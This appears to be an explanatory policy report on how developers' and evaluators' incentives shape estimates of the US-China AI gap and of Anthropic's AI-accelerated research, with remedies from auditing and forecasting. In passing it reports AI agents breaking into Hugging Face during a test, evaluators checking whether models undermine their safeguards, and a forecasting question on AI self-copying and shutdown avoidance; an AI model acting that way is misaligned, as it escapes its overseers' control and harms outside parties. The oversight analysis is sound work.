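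The cyber comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than how easily an attacker could use them. For the test, the two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an agency worried about misuse, the practical gap could therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

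A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. Mowshowitz writes that the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." If American progress had sped up by the factor of 1.9 in Anthropic's index, six months of it would equal more than 11 months at the old pace. A rival who had gone from eight months behind to six would then be further behind in ability. All these estimates leave out unreleased models on either side.

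David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued for speed both when he said America led China and when that lead appeared to be gone, which suggests that his estimate of the lead does not determine his policy. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." After Kimi K3 appeared, NDTV reported, he argued that it showed the country must not slow down with excessive regulation.

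### Nvidia and the charge of copying

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips developers use to train AI, would gain if the US relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In early 2025 the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion over chips it could no longer sell there. That November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

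Huang's phrase was not a measurement. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released the same week, was the best Chinese model so far but lagged behind the leading American ones. A close race would support Huang's case for selling more chips to China, because if export controls have not held China back, they may only cost American companies sales and encourage China to build its own chips.

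80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on reducing the risks of AI, also considers the gap small but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that China keeps up partly by using American chips, so stricter controls would widen the gap. Mowshowitz, too, objects that selling computing power to a rival is a strange response to the rival's success. Estimates of the present gap can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on how well Chinese developers would do without American chips.

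American developers explain Chinese progress differently. They accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting "billions of tokens", or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called the activity aggressive and malicious, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and said the Chinese government may have known about it.

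The distillation accusation suits companies whose Chinese competitors charge much less. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which building the same online coffee shop cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. The article notes that American developers and officials began warning about China's rise just as Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and that the warnings had raised the possibility of a ban on Chinese models. A ban would remove cheap competitors from the American market. But distillation is also awkward to discuss with investors, because it implies that others can cheaply copy what the companies are paying to develop.

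The amount of text does not show how much distillation helped. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, but a small number of well-chosen answers can teach a model a lot late in training. Mowshowitz thinks distillation was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it. He also expects the model to do better on tests than in practical use. If he is right, estimates based on test scores understate the gap, and the accusation would be accurate even though it also serves the interests of those making it.

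### What rival developers say about one another

Developers have reason to belittle a rival when competing for customers, and to make it sound formidable when seeking money or lighter rules. Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, did some of both. He wrote that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower costs were in line with the usual trend. This reassured anyone who feared that DeepSeek had overtaken Anthropic. He also argued that DeepSeek's progress made it more important to control chip exports, a policy that would hold the company back. CAISI later estimated that a different DeepSeek model was eight months behind, which suggests that his figure was at least reasonable.

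Two months later, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission, it asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. The claim may have been accurate, since the gap narrowed by most later estimates, but it also made OpenAI's requests seem more urgent.

Praise for a competitor can still serve the speaker's interests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as genuinely capable, according to NDTV. His praise could drive customers away from OpenAI, but the company might also gain if officials became more worried about China, which makes the praise weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports Moonshot's own claim that the model came close to the best from Anthropic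 and OpenAI. That claim is even weaker evidence. After the release, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

Developers also have reasons to hide whether they are ahead or behind. One that is behind may lose investors if they find out, and one that is far ahead may attract regulators and spur its rivals to work harder. Anthropic's policy can also require the company to delay development if it has a clear lead, which gives it an interest in judging its rivals to be close, even in internal assessments.

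Outsiders can compare only the models companies have released, so rankings depend on release dates as well as on what companies can build. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models. An observer could cite the July ranking to alarm Americans or the September one to reassure them.

### What happens when a developer believes a rival is close

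A mistaken belief about a rival can make AI development more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues showed why in 2016, using a model where each developer divides its effort between safety and speed. A developer with capability x that puts s (between 0 and 1) into safety performs at x − s. The best performer wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose the leader thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, and its capability is 0.6 ahead of a rival that puts nothing into safety. The leader can put almost 0.6 into safety and still win, which leaves just over a 40% risk of disaster. If it wrongly believes the rival is only 0.2 behind, it will put in less than 0.2, and the risk rises to more than 80%.

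Accurate information can also increase the risk in this model, because developers that learn they are close will cut safety to get ahead. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that this result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, cutting safety helps a developer less. Publishing everyone's capabilities then often reduces the risk, because developers that learn they are far apart compete less. But the risk rises again if the losers' AI can also cause disasters, because developers that are behind cut safety the most and every developer relies partly on the others' caution.

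These results come from assumed payoffs, not from data on real developers. Some evidence suggests that companies react to a rival's progress. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. The company released GPT-5.2 the same month. Outsiders can't tell whether the rush made the model less safe.

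If the models are right, a worst-case estimate of a rival's progress can itself create risk. An official who assumes that China is closer behind than the evidence suggests avoids being surprised, but may also persuade American developers to take risks that their actual lead makes unnecessary.

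## An outside assessment inside Anthropic in 2026

People who compare developers from outside see mainly the models they have released. Anthropic let METR see more than that several times in 2026, though the level of access varied widely. In the spring, for example, METR used some private documents to check the reasoning in a risk report Anthropic had already published. From August, it worked with Anthropic's own research data for 11 weeks. By the end, most of the METR staff on the project believed that progress had roughly doubled.

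### The May review of a staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

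METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in May, criticises how Anthropic ran the survey and reported its results:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% had to choose the same answer.
- The survey's title and opening line told employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.
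- Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
- One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which METR described as counting a missing response as a negative one.

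Following up only the worrying answers could only make the result more reassuring. If some of the other 11 employees had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

METR also objected that Anthropic had tried to rule out the wrong thing, the full replacement of researchers. AI could greatly accelerate progress without that, for instance if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

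METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model automating a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR recommended that the company also report measures such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, much the same kinds of data METR saw that autumn.

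### Eleven weeks with internal data

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to most of the material it asked for. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the list, which includes:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and on training compute
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- the amount of code employees wrote and what the company spent on running AI agents
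- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. METR could hardly have understood the data without such help, but this meant relying on the company's own experts to interpret it.

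The test scores covered three new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Without these models' scores, METR would have had much less evidence about the most recent months, when it thought AI was contributing most.

### How METR arrived at a doubling

METR compared how fast successive models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025:

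rate ratio = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's central estimate of the ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A hypothetical gain of 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year since would give this ratio. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which does not allow for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

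The ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If it was, and the company's normal pace in the invented example was 13 points a year, the same 19 points would give a ratio of only 1.5.

There is some reason to take this seriously, because Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had. A company that is catching up can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, so its progress may speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced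 him of it.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the recent period instead. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the spring, came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord got a ratio of about 1.4. In the invented example, 5 of the 19 points would come from the jump and 14 from the underlying trend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This does not fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate but in a few large steps, one of which may fall in the year being measured. But if the earlier period contained a similar step, subtracting only the later one would make the ratio too low. With only a year of recent data, one unusual model can change the result a lot.

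80,000 Hours reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and different sets of tests and models, and that almost every version gave a ratio of about two. These checks make it less likely that the result is a statistical accident, but they cannot show whether 2023 to 2025 was a fair baseline, or whether messier work has sped up as much as easily graded tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that progress on messier work has been much slower. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He says that from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than test results would suggest. His data are of little use for judging Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of similar detail and quality.

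METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too low. The rate of progress may still have been rising at the end of the assessment, and further automation could raise it again. The index has sometimes understated changes in what AI can do. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests had not accelerated much, even as it began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

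### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It argued in part that other explanations fit poorly. According to 80,000 Hours, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours.

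One researcher said in an interview that Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Staff told METR that AI still sped up research mainly by assisting people, although there were early signs of independent contributions in several parts of the training process.

The evidence for the 80% figure is much weaker than the evidence that scores rose faster. Timing alone does not establish a cause, and METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in the late-2025 acceleration. If AI's share has grown since then, the average over the whole year would be below 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure, so nobody outside can check how METR weighed these possibilities.

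METR found no significant shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

### Why staff can report twelve times while progress doubles

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them rose quickly during 2026. In the spring, Anthropic cited an estimate that Mythos made staff four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the estimate, taken literally, meant Anthropic would have done just as well with no AI if its technical employees could do four hours' work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely. Staff later estimated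 a gain of about six times for Claude Mythos 5, and by October those using the best internal model reported an average of about 12 times.

An average of 12 could be misleading even if everyone answered honestly. A few extreme answers can raise it a lot. If nine people said 3 and one said 93, the average would be 12. Staff who use the newest model most may also gain more from it than their colleagues. And people may be thinking of the tasks they use AI for, not their whole job. If AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

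Cotra's formula, in which algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, shows how much this matters. As before, assume that computing power supplies half of the growth in capabilities and keeps to its old path:

| What the 12 describes | Gain in research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research work | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Half of each person's work | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

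The first row is close to METR's estimate, and the second is slightly below the lowest figure METR thought unsurprising. The staff figure is therefore consistent with a doubling or with much less, which supports METR's decision to treat the polls as very weak evidence.

Other methods give smaller estimates of the gains for individual workers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his model and conclusion. METR's survey of technical workers had found median gains of no more than 2 times, and METR's *Featured Research* warns that even those may be too high. Anthropic's staff had better models than most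 of the workers surveyed, so some of the difference may be real.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and could publish its overall conclusions freely. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, because the redacted material included most of the evidence it had found most informative.

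Earlier reviews had not left such a large gap. In October 2025, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to a report on the risk of sabotage by its models were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that Anthropic was still weighing the decision. According to NDTV, McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, so he helps run the policy containing the threshold that METR's findings bear on.

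His argument is plausible for details such as which training methods had improved. It is harder to assess for the analysis of bottlenecks, where a conclusion published without the details might help competitors less. METR said that the material it could not publish made it take the doubling more seriously, so the redactions do not appear to have hidden evidence of slow progress. A company interested only in impressing investors would have had reason to leave that material in. Anthropic's choice is therefore consistent with its stated reason, but also with a wish to avoid alarming regulators.

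The redactions also distorted the debate that followed. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. If he is right, critics have been testing METR's weaker evidence and cannot test the rest. A reader who finds Ord's 1.4 persuasive must then decide how much to trust METR about documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

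### METR's own incentives

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it has two reasons to please them. It uses their models for free, and METR (2025) planned to base its regular risk assessments partly on information requested from them. A developer that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest, but it would still need access from the companies.

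It is not obvious which estimate this would favour. A finding of rapid progress could help Anthropic with investors a few weeks before its share sale, and it supported Amodei's September call to slow down. But it could also commit the company to expensive safeguards. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have to know which of these effects mattered most to the company.

METR's other interests favour a high estimate more clearly. It is part of a community that worries about losing control of AI, and it depends on donors. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement. A finding that little had changed would have made that work seem less urgent. Evidence of a dangerous acceleration also strengthens the case for placing evaluators inside companies, as METR does.

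METR's record gives some reassurance that it is impartial. In May it criticised Anthropic while the company could still veto publication. The same review judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low, which a group trying to cause alarm would have had less reason to do. In November METR reported disagreements within its own team and published reasons why its estimate might be too high. But sincere experts can still favour one side, as the forensic experts did, and no sceptical evaluator examined the same files.

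### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

80,000 Hours reports that METR analysed the private numbers behind Anthropic's August risk report and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was less than 2 was therefore literally true, but the 0.03 difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

Cotra, whose METR colleagues carried out the assessment, concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's best estimate roughly matches the doubling that the threshold requires. METR also thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration and that there was a significant risk of still faster progress.

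This case is weakest on the requirement that progress also be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.18 times as fast as before, because the other 20% of the increase has other causes. Progress with AI is then only about 1.6 times as fast as progress without it. With the same 80% share, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to meet the requirement. A speed-up that large would not surprise METR, but it is well above METR's best guess.

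The calculation could be too strict. New ideas tend to become harder to find, so Anthropic's progress might have slowed without AI. If it would have fallen to 95% of its old rate, then progress at 1.9 times the old rate would be exactly double what it would have been without AI.

Anthropic seems to have relied partly on the policy's provision that an expected doubling also counts. In its amended prospectus of 2 November, it said only that it might soon meet the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's latest filing says it has now met the threshold, because of both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Its plans for that point include protecting its models from theft by the best-resourced hackers and closely monitoring its AI development. As 80,000 Hours describes it, the filing says only that Anthropic is evaluating the implications. It is not the report McCandlish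 had promised "in the coming weeks", which was to contain the company's analysis of its speed, its position under the policy and new security measures.

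## Ways to offset the motives, and how well they have worked

Anthropic chose METR, decided which files it could see and redacted its report. Auditors in many other industries work on similar terms, and economists have tested what happens when those terms change. Other remedies try to improve forecasts, research departments or the position of employees who know the facts, instead of changing the auditor's terms.

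### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take all the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

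Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
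- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some measurements at factories that had kept the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new terms, at about 6% of readings. Factories under the new terms then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The dirtiest factories improved most.

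Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work, not from more honest auditors.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the results, and checks would achieve little if factories could still rehire lenient auditors.

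The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy in AI. A college can sample the same chimney twice, but there is no agreed way to measure the research speed-up from AI. A developer could approximate them by giving a second evaluator the same files for a random sample of its claims, without revealing the first evaluator's conclusions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI, for example, gave several institutes early and near-final versions of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that by the summer of 2026, some testers had only days for work that used to take weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" because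 companies give access voluntarily.

Testing only finished models also misses what happens during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Amodei promised such access in September, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

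Anthropic gave METR this access in October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

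Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are better than those for the autumn report on research speed, when Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Bargaining may partly explain the change. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

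Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological weapons, needs approval to publish. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Duflo and her colleagues used pooled funding in Gujarat. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, which is easier to arrange than a new source of funding.

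Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's access depends on company policy. Mother Jones reported that during METR's speed-up project, Anthropic offered a job to someone who co-wrote the report. That person declined, but METR's updated rules would now require them to withdraw from the work.

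Even examiners with legal powers can become too close to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners deferred too much to the banks they worked in. Daily contact gives evaluators better information, but it also leads them to see the people they assess as colleagues.

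The arrangements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees the team may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

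OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. It may matter more that Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a month, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

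In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

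None of the four will measure how fast OpenAI's research is moving. Outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to publish about that, although Mowshowitz considered its later release of data on successive models an excellent sign.

### What the White House accord and state laws add

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and unenforceable in court. The signatories choose their own reviewers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI can therefore claim to have kept its promise without giving anyone the employee-level access that Altman pledged.

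A law could take the choice of auditor away from developers, but prominent bills in California and Illinois would not have done so. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an auditor every year. Developers could have redacted the public version of the report, but the attorney general could have demanded the full one. Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, would also have required large developers to hire their own auditors.

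California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and state how far they used outside evaluators. It does not require audits, and a developer that used no evaluators could comply by saying so. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can limit the report |
|---|---|---|---|
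| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory, by hiring someone more lenient next time |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Nobody |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, by redacting within narrow categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, on stricter terms than METR's |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | The developer | The developer, in the public version only |

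METR's work at Anthropic is the only AI arrangement in the table that changes who pays the assessor, and none changes who chooses the assessor. A state can obtain evidence without an auditor by suing. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents that OpenAI would not have to show an assessor.

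### Declaring interests

Disclosure is easier than changing who pays, and most professions rely on it. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that shows how disclosure can backfire. Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers when the guesses were accurate and others when the guesses were high.

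Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid more when guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough, so they made larger errors and earned less than guessers who didn't know.

Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons the advice got worse. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, as the sender does in the cheap-talk model. They may also feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. A developer that has reminded readers of its commercial interest could feel just as free to exaggerate.

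Disclosure can work better if the adviser can avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often chose not to have one. METR takes no money from developers, and a rule requiring evaluators to publish such payments would give others a reason to refuse them. A disclosure rule would help less with interests that people can't easily give up, such as a developer's need for investment or a campaigner's long-held position.

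### Separating research from sales

In 2003, ten Wall Street banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion after investigators found that their analysts had praised shares publicly to win business for the banks. The settlement barred the banks from basing analysts' pay on investment banking revenue or taking analysts to pitches for that business, and it required research departments to have separate budgets and managers. For five years, the banks also had to buy research from independent firms and give it to their clients.

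Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that, after the reform, analysts were no longer more likely to issue optimistic recommendations about their bank's clients than about other companies. They were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones about clients. Recommendations overall also became less informative for investors.

The settlement seems to have worked mainly at the banks that signed it. Shane Corwin and colleagues reported in 2017 that the bias toward clients fell substantially at those banks but persisted at others, even though both groups faced new industry rules at about the same time. Specific obligations after a large penalty evidently changed behaviour more than general rules did.

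An AI developer could similarly separate the people who judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold from the people who sell it. The judges could report to a board committee and receive cash instead of shares. They would still depend on the company for their jobs, so they would not be outsiders. The Associated Press reported that the White House accord calls for a board committee, but a committee has little independence if executives control what information it gets.

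### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that a developer will announce a doubled research speed by a certain date. She can report 30%, or she can report 60% to attract attention:

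- Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.
- Reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.30.

Exaggeration makes the forecaster's expected score worse by 0.09, the square of the difference between her belief and her report. Any other dishonest report would also make her expected score worse.

Scoring helped in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Organisers used Brier scores to identify the best forecasters, most of whom stayed unusually accurate in later years. But the questions generally closed within a year and had clear answers.

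It is hard to judge a forecaster by one result. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who exaggerates that chance will beat an honest one three times in ten. After ten independent questions of this kind, the exaggerator would still be ahead about 15% of the time. AI forecasts are rarely independent, because one surprising model can settle many of them at once, so identifying the honest forecaster takes even longer.

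The penalty is even weaker for questions about the distant future. Someone who predicts a catastrophe in 2045 can gain attention and donations now, but won't receive a bad score for 19 years if the prediction is wrong. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the prediction. Ezra Karger and colleagues have tried to avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters who correctly predict what another skilled group will say. This gives an immediate score, but it wouldn't penalize a bias that both groups share.

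The research speed-up also lacks a clear outcome to score forecasts against. METR's estimate was so uncertain that nobody could confidently settle a bet on whether the speed-up had reached 2. Forecasters can bet on what METR or Anthropic will announce, but that would reward them for predicting an interested party's statement and give them a reason to copy that party's bias.

### Setting opposed experts to work together

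In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. The concerned participants were specialists in the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The institute asked both groups to explain their reasoning and to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

By the end, the median member of the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially toward the other. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

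The exchange did show that much of the disagreement was about how soon very bad outcomes could happen. When the two groups were asked about a wider set of such outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

In the economic models, an informed opponent helps by revealing private evidence, but the participants had none to reveal. They were also discussing an event decades away. A similar exchange about research speed could go better if the organisers gave both sides a developer's internal data, which might settle some of their factual disagreements. If it did not, readers would at least learn how much disagreement remains when both sides have better evidence.

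### Recording dissent and using rival teams

The dissents that US intelligence agencies record in their joint estimates can be valuable. Two dissents in the mistaken October 2002 estimate on Iraq were right. The State Department's analysts wrote that the evidence of a revived nuclear programme was not compelling, and the Energy Department's specialists doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium.

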